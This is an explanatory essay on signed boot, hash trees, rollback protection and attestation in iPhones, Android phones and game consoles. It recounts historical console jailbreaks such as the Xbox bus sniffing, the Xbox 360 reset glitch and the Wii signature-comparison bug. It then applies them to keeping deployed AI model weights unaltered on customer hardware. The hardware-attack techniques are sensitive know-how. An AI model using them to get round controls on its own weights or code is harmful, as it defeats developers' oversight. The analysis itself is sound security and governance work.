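# Verified boot on phones and game consoles, the record of jailbreaking and rooting, and what it shows about freezing AI systems

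## How signed boot works, and what freezing an AI system would mean

Verified boot, also called secure boot, ensures that a computer starts only with software its maker has approved. The maker signs the software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature whenever it starts. Phones and game consoles work this way, and some owners have been bypassing the check for about twenty-five years. People call this jailbreaking, or rooting when it means gaining full administrator rights on an Android phone.

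That contest bears on the newer question of whether a company can keep an AI system as released, safeguards included, on hardware somebody else holds. A company controls the system from day to day when it runs it in its own data centre. It gives up that control when it ships the system to other people's machines, but may still want the system to stay unchanged.

Phones and consoles are the longest-running large-scale attempt at something similar. Nintendo built a lockout chip into its Entertainment System in 1985, as Prado recounts in *Breaking the console*, and the first Xbox, in 2001, was one of the earliest major home consoles to check its software cryptographically from start-up. Writers on AI policy already cite the precedent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS for building controls into AI chips, cites the iPhone's block on unauthorised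 apps as an example of technology already in wide use.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that is computed from a file and serves as its fingerprint. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), the US government specification, covers several functions for computing hashes. One of them, SHA-256, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits. NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or work back from a hash to a file that produces it. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash, and the new hash will look nothing like the old one. In *Root of Trust*, Yan (2026) hashes a sentence about a student who got an A+, changes the A to a B, and gets an entirely different string.

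A manufacturer could protect a device with a hash alone, by writing the hash of the approved software into the chip and having the chip halt if the software in storage has a different hash. But as MIT course notes point out, such a chip would only ever accept one version of the software, so the manufacturer could never fix a mistake in it.

Digital signatures remove that limit. The maker generates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can show to anyone. It hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key:

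signature = Sign(Hash(file), private key)

Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(file, signature, public key), which returns true or false. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can make a signature that passes. The device therefore needs to store only the public key, and the maker can sign a new version at any time. This security depends on the private key staying private, and NIST warns that following the standard does not make a particular product secure. A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it, but anyone can still read the file.

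### A device that starts in four steps

Suppose a company makes a handheld game player called the Lark. When its owner presses the power button, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the factory built into the chip and that nobody can rewrite afterwards. The boot ROM contains the maker's public key. It loads the bootloader, a larger program that gets the memory and storage ready. The bootloader then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Finally, the kernel opens the system files, which are the menus, the settings, and the programs that run games.

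Each stage checks the next before handing over to it, and engineers call the whole sequence a chain of trust. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* and Android's *Verified Boot* both describe start-up sequences that follow this outline. An app is only as reliable as the operating system that verified it, which is only as reliable as the program that verified the operating system. The chain has to start with a component that everyone must trust without a check, and that component is in the hardware.

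Suppose now that someone changes a single byte.

No stage runs before the boot ROM to check it for changes. Its protection is physical, because its contents are part of the chip and software cannot overwrite them. The maker cannot overwrite them either, so a mistake in the boot ROM stays for the life of the chip.

Changing a byte in the bootloader changes its hash, so the signature check fails and the boot ROM stops. The owner then has to connect the Lark to a computer and restore the maker's software, much as with an iPhone. Whoever changed the byte cannot sign the changed bootloader without the private key, and cannot substitute their own public key because the real one is in the ROM.

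The bootloader checks the kernel in the same way. An Android phone reads the whole kernel into memory, hashes it and compares the result with the expected value, as Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains. If the two differ, Android does not load.

The system files are too large to check this way, because hashing several gigabytes at every start would keep the owner waiting. The maker prepares a hash tree instead. If the Lark has 4 gigabytes of system files, the maker cuts them into about a million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. It packs the hashes, 128 at a time, into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which it signs. A million blocks need three layers of hash blocks. To check any one block, the Lark hashes that block and the three above it, then compares the last result with the signed root, so it computes four hashes instead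 of a million.

The Lark checks each block only when reading it, so a changed byte may go unnoticed for months in a file that nobody opens. When an Android phone set up as Google recommends reads a corrupted block, it restarts at once and shows a warning about the corruption. From then on, it returns a read error in place of the bad data until the owner installs a fresh system.

All these checks examine files as they load, so a signed kernel that contains a programming error still passes them. Witchel writes in *Security*, a set of university lecture slides, that a chain of trust verifies the state in which software starts, but that this is often not enough to keep it secure while it runs. Some of the data a device reads while running cannot carry the maker's signature. Saved games are the usual example, because the player's own console writes them. If a signed game mishandles a malformed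 save, the player's data can run as code, and Prado describes several consoles that owners jailbroke this way.

### Old versions and distant servers

A signature does not expire on its own. If version 4 of the Lark's kernel has a security hole and version 5 closes it, version 4's signature is still valid, so an owner who reinstalls version 4 also brings back the hole. The boot ROM cannot detect the downgrade because, as MIT's *Trusted hardware* explains, it keeps no memory from one start to the next.

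The remedy is a counter that only goes up. Many chips have fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Copperhead, a company that makes a hardened version of Android, describes phone makers using such fuses to write their own keys into a chip irreversibly. A row of fuses can also serve as the counter. When the Lark moves to version 5, it burns its fifth fuse, and from then on it will not start any version numbered below five. The version number is inside the signed file, so the owner cannot edit it. This protection, called anti-rollback, works only if the maker raises the count. If the Lark's maker shipped version 5 without having the fifth fuse burned, version 4 would still start.

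Everything so far takes place inside the device. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere find out what the device started. A protected part of the chip holds a register, *R*, which goes to zero at every restart. Before each stage runs, the stage before it hashes it and folds the hash *m* into the register:

*R* ← Hash(*R* followed by *m*)

Software can fold more values into the register but cannot set it to a number of its choosing, so after the Lark's last stage *R* depends on every stage and on their order. Changing one byte in any stage gives a different *R*. To check the Lark's state, a server sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with *R*, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number keeps the owner from replaying an answer that was true earlier. In the terms of *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler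 and colleagues, the Lark is the attester, its signed statement is evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party (a bank, in one of their examples) decides whether to do business.

Attestation gives the maker grounds to withhold something, such as online play, but it does not stop altered software from starting. A correct value of *R* also does not prove that the expected software is running. MIT's teachers list other ways to get that value, such as an attacker exploiting a bug in one of the early stages and then feeding the register the hashes that the server expects.

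### What an owner may want, and what an owner can do

People who break a device's lock have different goals. Some want to run unapproved code, such as a home-made game. Others want to read something the device protects, such as the key that decrypts films or commercial games. Others want the change to survive a restart, so that they don't have to redo it each time the Lark starts.

A single break may achieve one of these without the others. The iPhone jailbreak checkra1n, which MIT's *Case Study* (2023) describes, used errors in the boot ROM's USB code that Apple could never repair on phones already sold. Yet it did not bypass the signature check entirely, so owners had to run it again after every restart. The key that protects the user's data is kept in a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, so controlling the main processor does not expose it. Conversely, someone who measures a chip's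 power consumption closely enough may recover a key while the device runs only software its maker approved. If the maker's private signing key leaks, the device's owner can sign any software, and the device will accept it at every start.

How hard these protections are to break depends on the attacker's access to the device. A remote attacker can only send it data, such as a web page, a message, or a malformed network packet. The owner and the maker are usually on the same side against a remote attacker, since neither wants a stranger's software on the phone. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the owner, who has the device in hand and can open it, refuse updates, disconnect it from the network, try an attack ten thousand times, and buy another device if it breaks.

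Engineers can offer much weaker guarantees against this second person. Cryptographers can assume that an attacker has limited computing power, and programmers can assume that an attacker will send any input at all. MIT's *Hardware Security* (2023) says that there is no comparably clean statement of what a person with physical access can do. Such a person can put probes on a chip's pins, record its radio or light emissions, or disturb it with heat or a laser until it makes a mistake. Deliberately causing mistakes is called fault injection or glitching. On the Lark, the signature check ends in a single decision to continue or halt. An owner who disturbs the chip at that instant, so that it skips the decision, gets past the check without forging a signature or needing a key. There are principled defences, but each relies on an assumption. For example, designers can build a signing circuit that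 leaks nothing to someone who probes up to a given number of its wires, but the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker probes more.

Nintendo's 1985 lockout chip exchanged a stream of bits with a twin inside each licensed cartridge and reset the console once a second if the streams disagreed. Atari's subsidiary Tengen worked out the program and cloned the chip, but owners found it simpler to open the console and cut some of the chip's pins. Some makers of unlicensed cartridges disabled the chip with a voltage spike. MIT's teachers call security against physical attackers "a gray area", where designers can make attacks harder but few ideas bring a big improvement. CNAS, which is confident in chip-based controls, concedes that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these controls to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

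### Freezing a model

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how a model turns input into output. A separate program loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Freezing an AI system means preventing whoever holds the machine from altering or replacing the weights and code that the developer released.

The definition deliberately allows the developer to sign and release new versions. It also allows users to enter any prompt, and a frozen model will respond differently to different inputs. AI researchers also use the word "jailbreak" for a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Freezing does not protect against such prompts because they change neither weights nor code.

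A lock can freeze a model only if three conditions hold. First, the machine must check the weights. Suppose the Lark's maker adds an AI companion with eight billion weights of one byte each. Changing one byte would then change one weight, and the hash tree that covered the system files would cover this file too, still in three layers. Second, the weights must be protected in memory while the model runs, because a check at loading time does not detect later changes. Third, the anti-rollback counter must cover the weights, or the owner can go back to an earlier signed model with weaker safeguards.

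The machine must also check the code that runs the weights. An altered program could leave the weights file untouched but add a small set of extra numbers to the weights during the calculation, which has the same effect as editing the file. It could also drop the instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, skip a filter on the output, or load a different model. Because that program depends on the kernel, and the kernel on the bootloader, the machine must check the entire chain of trust.

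The last condition, that nobody can read the weights out, has no close counterpart in an ordinary phone lock. A phone maker could publish its whole operating system and still keep altered copies off its phones, because the lock controls what the phone will start. Weights are numbers that work on any machine with enough memory. An owner who can read them can copy them to an unlocked computer and change them there, while the original stays on the Lark with every signature intact. Witchel distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody writes to the data, from privacy, which means that nobody reads it. Signed boot provides integrity, but freezing needs both. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, has given up privacy from the start.

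The usual way to keep weights private is to ship them encrypted and decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for a manufacturer that wants to hide a model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The device sends attestation evidence to the manufacturer's server, which releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only if the evidence passes its checks.

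The owner's three aims differ in importance for a frozen AI system and a console. Running unapproved code defeats the checks on one machine, and the owner has to repeat the work after each restart if the change does not persist. The weights need to be read only once, by anyone, on any one machine. After that, persistence no longer matters, and no fuse or update can revoke the copy. Attestation helps only until the server releases the key, because the server then has no further control over a machine that runs offline.

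## Design documents: how Apple, Google and console makers build the lock

Apple and Google both publish detailed descriptions of how their phones check software. The current edition of Apple's security guide (Apple, 2026) covers iOS 26.1 and came out in January, the latest release listed in Apple's *Document revision history*. Google releases Android's design and source code through the Android Open Source Project because many other companies build phones on it. Console makers have published much less. For the consoles of the 2000s, some of the people who broke their security provide a useful comparison.

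A maker's design documents are good evidence of what it meant to build and how the parts work together. They cannot settle whether the lock holds, because the code that performs a check can contain a mistake even if the documents describe the check accurately. The iPhones that checkra1n jailbroke followed Apple's published start-up sequence, but checkra1n exploited a mistake in the USB code, and design documents rarely describe code at that level of detail.

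### The iPhone from boot ROM to system files

When an iPhone starts, its main processor runs the boot ROM, which contains the public key of Apple's certificate authority, the body that vouches for Apple's other signing keys. The boot ROM uses that key to check iBoot, Apple's bootloader, and iBoot then checks the kernel and starts it. Phones with an A9 chip or older have a small extra bootloader between the boot ROM and iBoot. The cellular modem has its own processor, which checks its own software with its own keys.

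An iPhone that fails a check enters one of two repair modes. The normal operating system is not running in these modes, which would make them a good starting point for a thief. The chip therefore records in a register which mode it is entering, and the Secure Enclave uses that record to limit access to user data. Apple added this protection for one mode with the A10 chip and for the other with the A12.

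iBoot makes one more check before it starts the kernel. Since iOS 15, Apple has kept the operating system's files on a signed system volume, as Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains. A hash tree covers all the data in every file, and Apple calls its root the seal. During an update, the phone computes the seal from the files it has just written and compares it with the value Apple signed. iBoot verifies the seal again at every start, and if it does not match, the phone asks the owner to update. While the phone runs, the kernel hashes system data as it reads them and withholds anything that does not match.

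The seal covers the system's files, including non-program files such as images and settings. Apps are stored outside the sealed volume, and the kernel checks them separately, through code signing, whenever it loads a piece of their code into memory to run it.

The same seal protects macOS, but a Mac's owner can choose a lower security setting and turn the seal off. Nobody can turn it off on an iPhone. The mechanism is much the same on both, so Apple's strictness toward iPhone owners is a policy choice rather than a technical necessity.

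### Signing for one phone at a time

On the Lark, a row of fuses kept the owner from going back to an old version. Apple puts the refusal on its own server. Apple's *Secure software updates* sets out the exchange. A phone that is about to install a version sends the server a hash of each part of the software, such as iBoot, the kernel and the system image. It also sends its ECID, a 64-bit number that identifies its chip, and a random number for this one request, called a nonce. The server compares the hashes with the versions that Apple currently allows. If it finds a match, it adds the phone's ECID to the hashes and signs the result:

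approval = Sign(hash with ECID, Apple's private key)

The phone stores Apple's approval with the software. At every start, the chain of trust checks that the signature is Apple's, and that the phone's unique chip ID (ECID) and the hash of the software it has just loaded match what Apple signed.

Suppose version 8 of the system has a security hole, version 9 closes it, and Apple later stops signing version 8. Ana's phone runs version 9, and she wants version 8 back. She has a perfect copy, but Apple's server will not sign it. Her friend Ben never updated, so his phone holds a valid approval for version 8. Ana copies that approval, but her phone rejects it because it contains the ECID of Ben's chip. She then finds an approval that she saved when her own phone first installed version 8. It has the right ECID, but her phone rejects it too, because it contains an old nonce and the phone has since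 made a new one.

Ana gains nothing by learning Ben's ECID either. Apple does not consider the ECID a secret, because knowing a chip's number does not let anyone sign for it.

Ben's phone keeps starting version 8, which still has the hole, for as long as he leaves it alone. The check at start-up uses the approval already on the phone and does not need the server. Apple can therefore stop people from installing older versions, but this system does not force anyone to update. It also requires a connection to Apple for every installation. The advantage is that Apple can withdraw a version overnight without changing anything on the phones, whereas a fuse counter rises only when a device takes an update.

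An AI developer could release a model the same way. It would sign each copy for one machine and refuse to sign releases whose safeguards had turned out to be weak, but a machine like Ben's could keep running an older release.

### The Secure Enclave

The Secure Enclave has been in every iPhone since the 5s, on the same chip as the main processor. It protects the keys to the owner's files and processes fingerprint and face data. Apple intends it to keep this data safe even if an attacker takes over the main processor's kernel, so it cannot depend on the main chain of trust.

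The Secure Enclave therefore starts separately. The main processor gives it a copy of sepOS, the Enclave's operating system, and the Enclave's own boot ROM checks the hash and signature. If the signature is wrong, the boot ROM blocks any use of the Enclave until the chip resets.

Each Enclave has a unique key, the UID, in fuses on the chip. Since the A9, the Enclave has generated this key itself during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever see it. The encryption of the phone's files depends on the UID, so the files are unreadable if someone moves the storage to another phone. Another key, the GID, is the same in every device with the same model of chip. Software, including sepOS, cannot read either key. It can only have an encryption circuit use a key and return the result.

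The Enclave keeps its working data in the phone's ordinary memory chips, where someone with probes could read or alter it. A circuit called the Memory Protection Engine guards against this. At each start, the Enclave's boot ROM picks a random key. When the Enclave writes a block of data, the engine encrypts it and computes a tag, a short value that depends on the block and the key. When the Enclave reads the block back, the engine checks the tag before decrypting. If the tag is wrong, the Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

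An attacker could still get around the tag with a replay attack, by recording a block and its tag, waiting for the Enclave to write something new there, and then putting the old pair back. The old tag would still match the old block. Since the A11 chip, the engine has also stored a number with each block that changes whenever the block changes. A hash tree protects these numbers, and its root is in memory inside the Enclave, where probes on the memory chips can't reach it.

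Apple can sign the root of the tree that covers the system files in advance because those files do not change between updates. The Enclave's data change all the time, so the engine has to update every layer of the Enclave's tree at each write.

A frozen model's weights would also need this kind of protection, but Apple applies it only to memory reserved for the Enclave. Since the A14, the engine that protects this memory has had a second key for data the Enclave shares with the Secure Neural Engine, which runs Face ID's neural networks. Phones therefore already protect memory for one small AI task, though the purpose is to keep other software from reading the owner's face data.

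Apple could never repair a mistake in the Enclave's boot ROM, so it also guards against one. From the A13 onward, a Boot Monitor resets the Enclave's processor whenever new code is about to run, hashes that code, and folds the hash into a running total, much like the register *R* in remote attestation. Some of the Enclave's keys depend on the final total, so altered software would get different keys and could not decrypt what the genuine software had stored.

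### Android's signed table

Google designs Android's lock, and each manufacturer adapts it to its own phones and uses its own keys. Verified Boot first appeared in Android 4.4. Early versions warned the owner about corruption but still started the phone. Android 7.0 was the first version to prevent a corrupted phone from starting. Android 8.0 introduced the current design, Android Verified Boot, which added protection against rollback to older software.

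An Android phone stores its kernel in a partition called boot and most of the operating system in partitions called system and vendor. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes another small partition, vbmeta, which holds a signed table. The table contains a hash of the whole boot partition and the root of a hash tree for each of system and vendor. The bootloader uses its copy of the maker's public key to check the table's single signature, and can then trust every hash in the table.

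The phone's maker can also delegate a partition to another organisation by putting that organisation's public key in the table instead of a hash. The organisation can then sign and update the partition without involving the maker each time. The maker can cancel the delegation by shipping a new table. An AI developer could in principle sign a partition of weights this way on another company's phone.

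The kernel component that checks the hash trees is called dm-verity, and the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* includes a small example. It works like the Lark's tree, with 128 hashes to a block, but covers a partition of only 32,768 blocks, or 128 megabytes. The tree has these layers:

| Layer | Number of blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 32,768 | The files themselves |
| First layer of hashes | 256 | One hash for each data block |
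| Second layer of hashes | 2 | One hash for each block in the first layer |
| Top block | 1 | Two hashes, one for each block in the second layer |

The hash of the top block, called the root hash, comes from the signed table and is the only value the kernel takes on trust.

Suppose a program reads data block 20,000. The kernel hashes the block and compares the result with entry 32 of block 156 in the first layer (counting from zero, 156 × 128 + 32 = 20,000). It then hashes block 156 and compares the result with entry 28 of block 1 in the second layer (1 × 128 + 28 = 156). Next, it hashes block 1 and compares the result with entry 1 of the top block. Finally, it hashes the top block and compares the result with the root hash.

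Someone who wants to change block 20,000 unnoticed must also change its hash in block 156. That alters the hash of block 156, so they must correct the second layer, then the top block, and finally the root hash, which is in a table they cannot sign.

The tree in this example adds 259 blocks to 32,768, an increase of less than one per cent. On real phones, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*, the tree often takes less than 30 megabytes. The extra hashing adds little time because reading from storage is already slow.

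The tree's protection also depends on settings. One option checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, which catches changes made while the device was off but misses changes made while it runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this option is for devices with little memory or a slow processor. Another option makes the kernel log a corrupted block and let the read go ahead. A device with that setting would use altered files even if it had a valid signature and a complete tree.

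### Rollback indexes and boot colours

Android's documentation describes the kind of attack that old-version protection is meant to stop. An attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel and takes control of the phone, but only until the next restart. Before then, they install an older, properly signed version of Android that has a worse flaw. After restarting the phone, they use that flaw to install software that survives restarts, which gives them permanent control and lets them turn off updates.

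To prevent this, each signed table carries a rollback index, a number that the maker raises when it fixes security flaws. The phone stores the last index it has seen and rejects any table with a lower one. Because different organisations may sign different partitions, there can be several indexes, and the phone checks that for every *n*:

rollback_index[*n*] ≥ stored_rollback_index[*n*]

Many Android phones keep two copies of the system, in slots A and B, and install each update in the slot that is not in use. In Google's example, slot A has the indexes 42 and 101, and slot B has 43 and 103. If B held a faulty update and the phone raised its stored numbers to 43 and 103 as soon as B started, the phone would refuse to go back to A and would have nothing left to run. A bootloader may therefore raise the numbers only at the restart after B has been shown to work, and the old version can still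 start until then.

The phone has to store the numbers where the operating system cannot change them without detection, which Google calls "tamper-evident" storage. Some devices that use U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, keep the numbers in an area of the flash chip that accepts only authenticated writes. If a manufacturer never sets an index, it stays at zero and the protection has no effect.

After these checks, the phone is in one of four states, which the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* identifies by colour.

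| State | What it means | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The phone is locked and the maker's key verifies the software | No warning |
| Yellow | The phone is locked and a key that the owner installed verifies the software | A ten-second warning with a short fingerprint of the key |
| Orange | The owner has unlocked the phone, which no longer insists on a valid signature | A ten-second warning that nobody can guarantee the software |
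| Red | The phone has found corrupted system files, or no valid system at all | A warning to acknowledge in the first case; in the second, the phone does not start |

In Android's yellow boot state, the phone still verifies its software at boot, but against a key the owner installed instead of the manufacturer's. The iPhone has no equivalent. An Android owner can install a key only while the phone is unlocked. Unlocking, where the manufacturer allows it, erases the owner's data and resets the stored rollback indexes to zero.

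Google's *VerifiedBootState* defines green as a full chain of trust that includes the bootloader. But Google's kit does not secure the bootloader itself. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* puts that out of scope, which leaves the chip maker and the phone maker to protect it. The bootloader also reports the colour to Android, so an altered bootloader can report green.

### Four consoles compared in 2010

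At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2010, a hacker conference, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, compared the protections of the first Xbox, the Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. The speakers belonged to a group called fail0verflow, and their main subject was how they had broken the PlayStation 3. Their table counts fourteen protections:

| Protection | Consoles with it, out of four | What it adds |
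|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM on the processor | 4 | Nobody can replace the first code by swapping a separate chip |
| Public-key signatures | 4 | The console can check software without holding the key that signs it |
| Chain of trust | 3 | Each stage checks the next |
| Signed programs | 3 | The check extends to the programs that the console runs |
| Per-console keys | 3 | A secret taken from one console does not open the others |
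| Keys stored on the processor | 2 | Nobody can read the keys from a separate chip |
| Security coprocessor | 2 | A separate processor handles keys and checks |
| Hypervisor | 2 | A small program supervises the kernel |
| Encrypted storage | 2 | Nobody can read the console's storage on a computer |
| Encrypted and signed game media | 1 | The protection covers everything on a disc, including data |
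| Self-signed storage | 1 | The console signs its own data and can detect outside changes |
| Encrypted or hashed memory | 1 | Probes on the memory chips reveal or change much less |
| Separate user and kernel modes | 1 | Games run with fewer rights than the system |
| Anti-downgrade fuses | 1 | The console refuses older versions |

The Xbox 360 encrypted and hashed its memory. A console's processor and memory are usually separate chips connected by wires on the circuit board, so an owner who opens the case can record or interfere with the data travelling between them, even after every signature check has passed. Encryption makes the recorded data useless, and hashing lets the processor detect changes. The PlayStation 3 had no such protection, and in 2010 George Hotz, known as geohot, disturbed its memory chips until he gained access to the hypervisor.

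A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system's kernel and controls what the kernel may do with memory. On an ordinary computer, whoever takes over the kernel controls everything. On a console with a hypervisor, the kernel needs the hypervisor's permission to, for example, treat a block of data as code, and the hypervisor can deny it if the block has no valid signature. The Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 both had hypervisors. On the PlayStation 3, a series of small loaders started the hypervisor, then the game operating system above it, with games at the top. The loaders ran on a processor core that could seal off its own memory from the rest of the chip.

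Modern iPhones use the Page Protection Layer, or the Secure Page Table Monitor on chips from the A15 onward, to allow only signed and trusted code to run. Macs have the same components without that restriction, because Apple designs macOS to run any code.

Per-console keys limit how far a break spreads. If every console shared one secret key, one person with a laboratory could extract and publish it, which would open every console. If each console has its own key, the same work opens only one. The iPhone uses both kinds of key, with a UID unique to each device and a GID shared by all processors in the same class of devices. Per-machine keys would do less to protect a frozen AI model, because weights leaked from one machine can be copied and run on others.

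Fuses can serve more than one purpose. The same slides list fuses on both the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3, but show fuses that block downgrades on only one of the four consoles. That console is probably the Xbox 360, because the slides also record a PlayStation 3 downgrade in 2010.

### Whom the designs are meant to stop

Apple's *System security overview* says that secure boot protects against malware that infects a device at start-up. It describes downgrading to older software as a way to steal the user's data. Android's developers describe the threat as code from "an attacker or corruption" and define verified boot as a way of assuring the user that the software is intact. Both accounts present the lock as protection for the owner. The iPhone's lock also stops the owner, however, because its signature check does not distinguish a thief's software from the owner's.

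The consoles' locks seem designed to stop a different opponent. Encrypted memory and keys stored inside the processor make most sense against somebody who has opened the machine, usually its owner. Bushing and colleagues listed piracy as the effect of breaking the locks on the GameCube, the Xbox, the Nintendo DS, the PSP and the Wii. Microsoft later designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owners would attack it physically. A developer that freezes an AI system on a customer's machine faces the same opponent, so the consoles are the closer precedent.

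Apple has some defences against physical attacks. The Enclave runs at a lower clock speed, partly to make attacks on its clock and power supply harder, and its encryption circuit has had defences against power measurement since the A9. Apple mostly writes that a feature "helps" or is "designed" to do something, so a reader cannot tell how much an attack would cost.

### What the designs leave open

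Neither phone maker signs the owner's photos, messages and settings, just as console makers don't sign saved games. dm-verity works only on partitions that the phone does not write to. Apple encrypts the data volume and never mounts it during an update, so nothing can read or write it then, but encryption does not show that a file is harmless. If a signed program opens a malformed file at every start and mishandles it, an attacker's code can survive restarts. One of the four consoles had self-signed storage, which let it reject a file edited on a computer but not a bad file that its own software wrote.

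An AI system that keeps notes or memories between sessions would have the same difficulty. The signature would not cover those files, and they could change the system's behaviour even if the weights stayed the same.

Manufacturers can also leave a gap when they set up the lock. The Android Open Source Project warns that its integration rules are only recommendations, even where they say "must". Android's build system signs with a test key from the public source code unless the manufacturer changes the default. A phone sold trusting that key would accept software signed by anyone who had downloaded the key. It would still have a signed table and a complete hash tree, and could show the green boot state.

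Signed code may also contain mistakes. The Android Open Source Project describes verified boot as establishing that code is authentic and has no "known security flaws", and the rollback index covers only flaws that somebody has found, reported and fixed. To guard against undiscovered flaws, phone makers add protections that work while the software runs. Apple's are mostly in hardware, and the newest, Memory Integrity Enforcement, came with the A19 and M5 chips. Apple claims that these features block common methods of attack and greatly limit the damage an attacker can do if their code does run.

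## Case reports: consoles broken from 2001 to 2026

Breaking a console's lock reveals a false assumption that its designers relied on. It also shows whether the maker can still do anything about the consoles it has already sold.

### The first Xbox: a secret on exposed wires

Microsoft built the first Xbox mostly from PC parts, including a relative of Intel's Pentium III processor. It hid the first code to run, a small boot block, inside a support chip called the MCPX. The boot block decrypted and checked the bootloader, the bootloader did the same for the kernel, and the kernel checked the signatures on games.

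Microsoft relied on the boot block staying secret. But the processor was a separate chip, and the boot block travelled to it unencrypted over the HyperTransport bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Andrew "bunnie" Huang's 2002 MIT memo describes how he attached custom recording hardware to the wires and read the code as it passed. Prado points out that Huang did not have to open a chip to do this.

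The recording exposed the key that decrypted the bootloader. The boot block decrypted the bootloader and looked for an expected value in the result, but at this stage it did not check a public-key signature, so anyone with the key could encrypt their own bootloader and it would pass. Replacement boot code soon followed, including Cromwell, which people used to start Linux.

Microsoft could not change the boot block in consoles it had already sold. It changed the block in later consoles, but hackers bypassed that too.

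Owners could also take control of the Xbox without opening it. Three games, *MechAssault*, *Splinter Cell* and *007: Agent Under Fire*, did not check the length of the data in a saved game. Xbox games ran with the same rights as the kernel, so a malformed save for any of them gave its author control of the whole console.

### The Xbox 360: half a number, then a reset pulse

The Xbox 360 had a hypervisor, encrypted memory and fuses that prevented it from running old software versions. Its first serious failure came from a faulty range check in the hypervisor. The kernel called hypervisor routines by passing a 64-bit number that selected the routine. The hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of that number against the permitted range, but used all 64 to look up the routine.

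The Xbox 360's hypervisor checked only the lower bits of a system call number but used the whole number to find the code to run. The upper bits also determined whether the processor treated memory as encrypted, so an attacker could send the hypervisor to unprotected memory and make it run whatever code was there. Hackers first used the flaw through a modified copy of the game *King Kong*.

Microsoft corrected the check with an update in early 2007. The fuses were meant to prevent a return to the faulty kernel, but in 2009 hackers restored it. They rewrote the console's storage with the old kernel, an old bootloader and altered firmware for the system management controller, a small processor that handles jobs such as power. No stage of the chain of trust checked that firmware. Microsoft had also left a debugging port open briefly during start-up, and the hackers used it to make the main processor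 run the old kernel. Prado blames the combination of the open port, the unchecked firmware and weak rollback protection. Another update closed this route.

Updates could not stop the next attack, the Reset Glitch Hack, which two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros published in 2011. It uses on a real console the attack that the first chapter of this contest imagined for the Lark.

In the reset glitch hack on the Xbox 360, the attacker slows the processor and sends a very short pulse down its reset line just as it compares the bootloader's hash with the expected one. The processor then continues as if the hashes matched and runs a modified bootloader. The parts were cheap, and no update could change how the chip reacted to the pulse. Microsoft dealt with the attack only by changing the hardware of later consoles.

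### The Wii: a comparison that stopped early

A Wii checks a file's signature by processing it with Nintendo's public key, which yields the hash that Nintendo signed, and then comparing that hash with one it computes from the file. The mathematics was sound, but Nintendo's programmers compared the hashes with a function meant for text. In the language they used, a zero byte marks the end of text, so the function stopped at the first zero byte and reported a match if everything before it agreed.

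A forger can alter a program and attach a signature made entirely of zeros. Processing that signature with the public key gives a hash of zeros. If the altered program's own hash also begins with a zero byte, the function reports a match without checking the other 19 bytes, because it treats a zero byte as the end of the text. About one hash in 256 begins with a zero byte, so the forger changes an unused part of the program and hashes it again until one does, which takes a few hundred tries. If the function had compared all 20 bytes, the forger would have needed about 2¹⁶⁰ tries.

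An attacker who could forge signatures still had to get some code running first. The Twilight Hack did that with a saved game for *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess* that gave the hero's horse a name too long for the space the game had set aside. Nintendo repaired the signature check and closed one entry point after another, but hackers kept finding new ones. bushing and colleagues counted nine firmware updates in three years, which together added one real new feature.

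The same mistake was also in an early bootloader, but there Nintendo fixed it only in new consoles. It could not fix existing ones because the factory had burned the bootloader's hash into the chip, so a corrected version would not have started. Bushing and colleagues put the number of Wiis with a vulnerable bootloader at 30 million out of 73 million.

### The PlayStation 3: strong parts that did little

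Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux under the hypervisor's control. After George Hotz attacked the hypervisor from Linux, Sony removed the feature from consoles people already owned.

In 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak broke the PlayStation 3's kernel. It imitated a hub with several gadgets plugged in, and the descriptions it sent of them corrupted the kernel's memory until the kernel ran the device's code. The hypervisor and the sealed processor core both remained intact, but owners could run copied games anyway. Bushing and colleagues marked the hypervisor "useless" on their slide. It let the kernel run any memory as code without checking for a signature, so once hackers controlled the kernel, they could change it to run games from the hard disk.

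The sealed core did not help much either. It was designed to decrypt programs without exposing the keys, but it did this for whoever controlled the main processor, so the group could read all of Sony's code without having any of Sony's keys.

Sony fixed the USB vulnerability, but hackers restored it by going back to older software. The console had a service mode for repairs, which a special USB device unlocked with a secret key. Hackers extracted that key and used a leaked Sony service program to install the old versions.

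The group then sought the keys in the sealed core. So that Sony could withdraw bad software, the loaders in the core read a revocation list of programs they should no longer accept. A loader copied this list into its sealed memory and took the list's length from a field in the list itself. By supplying a false length, the group made the copy overrun its space and overwrite the loader's own code, which let them extract the loaders' decryption keys.

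With those keys they could decrypt Sony's software on their own computers. They still could not make a program that an untouched PlayStation 3 would accept, because the program needed a signature made with Sony's private key, which was not in the console. They worked out the private key from signatures that Sony had published.

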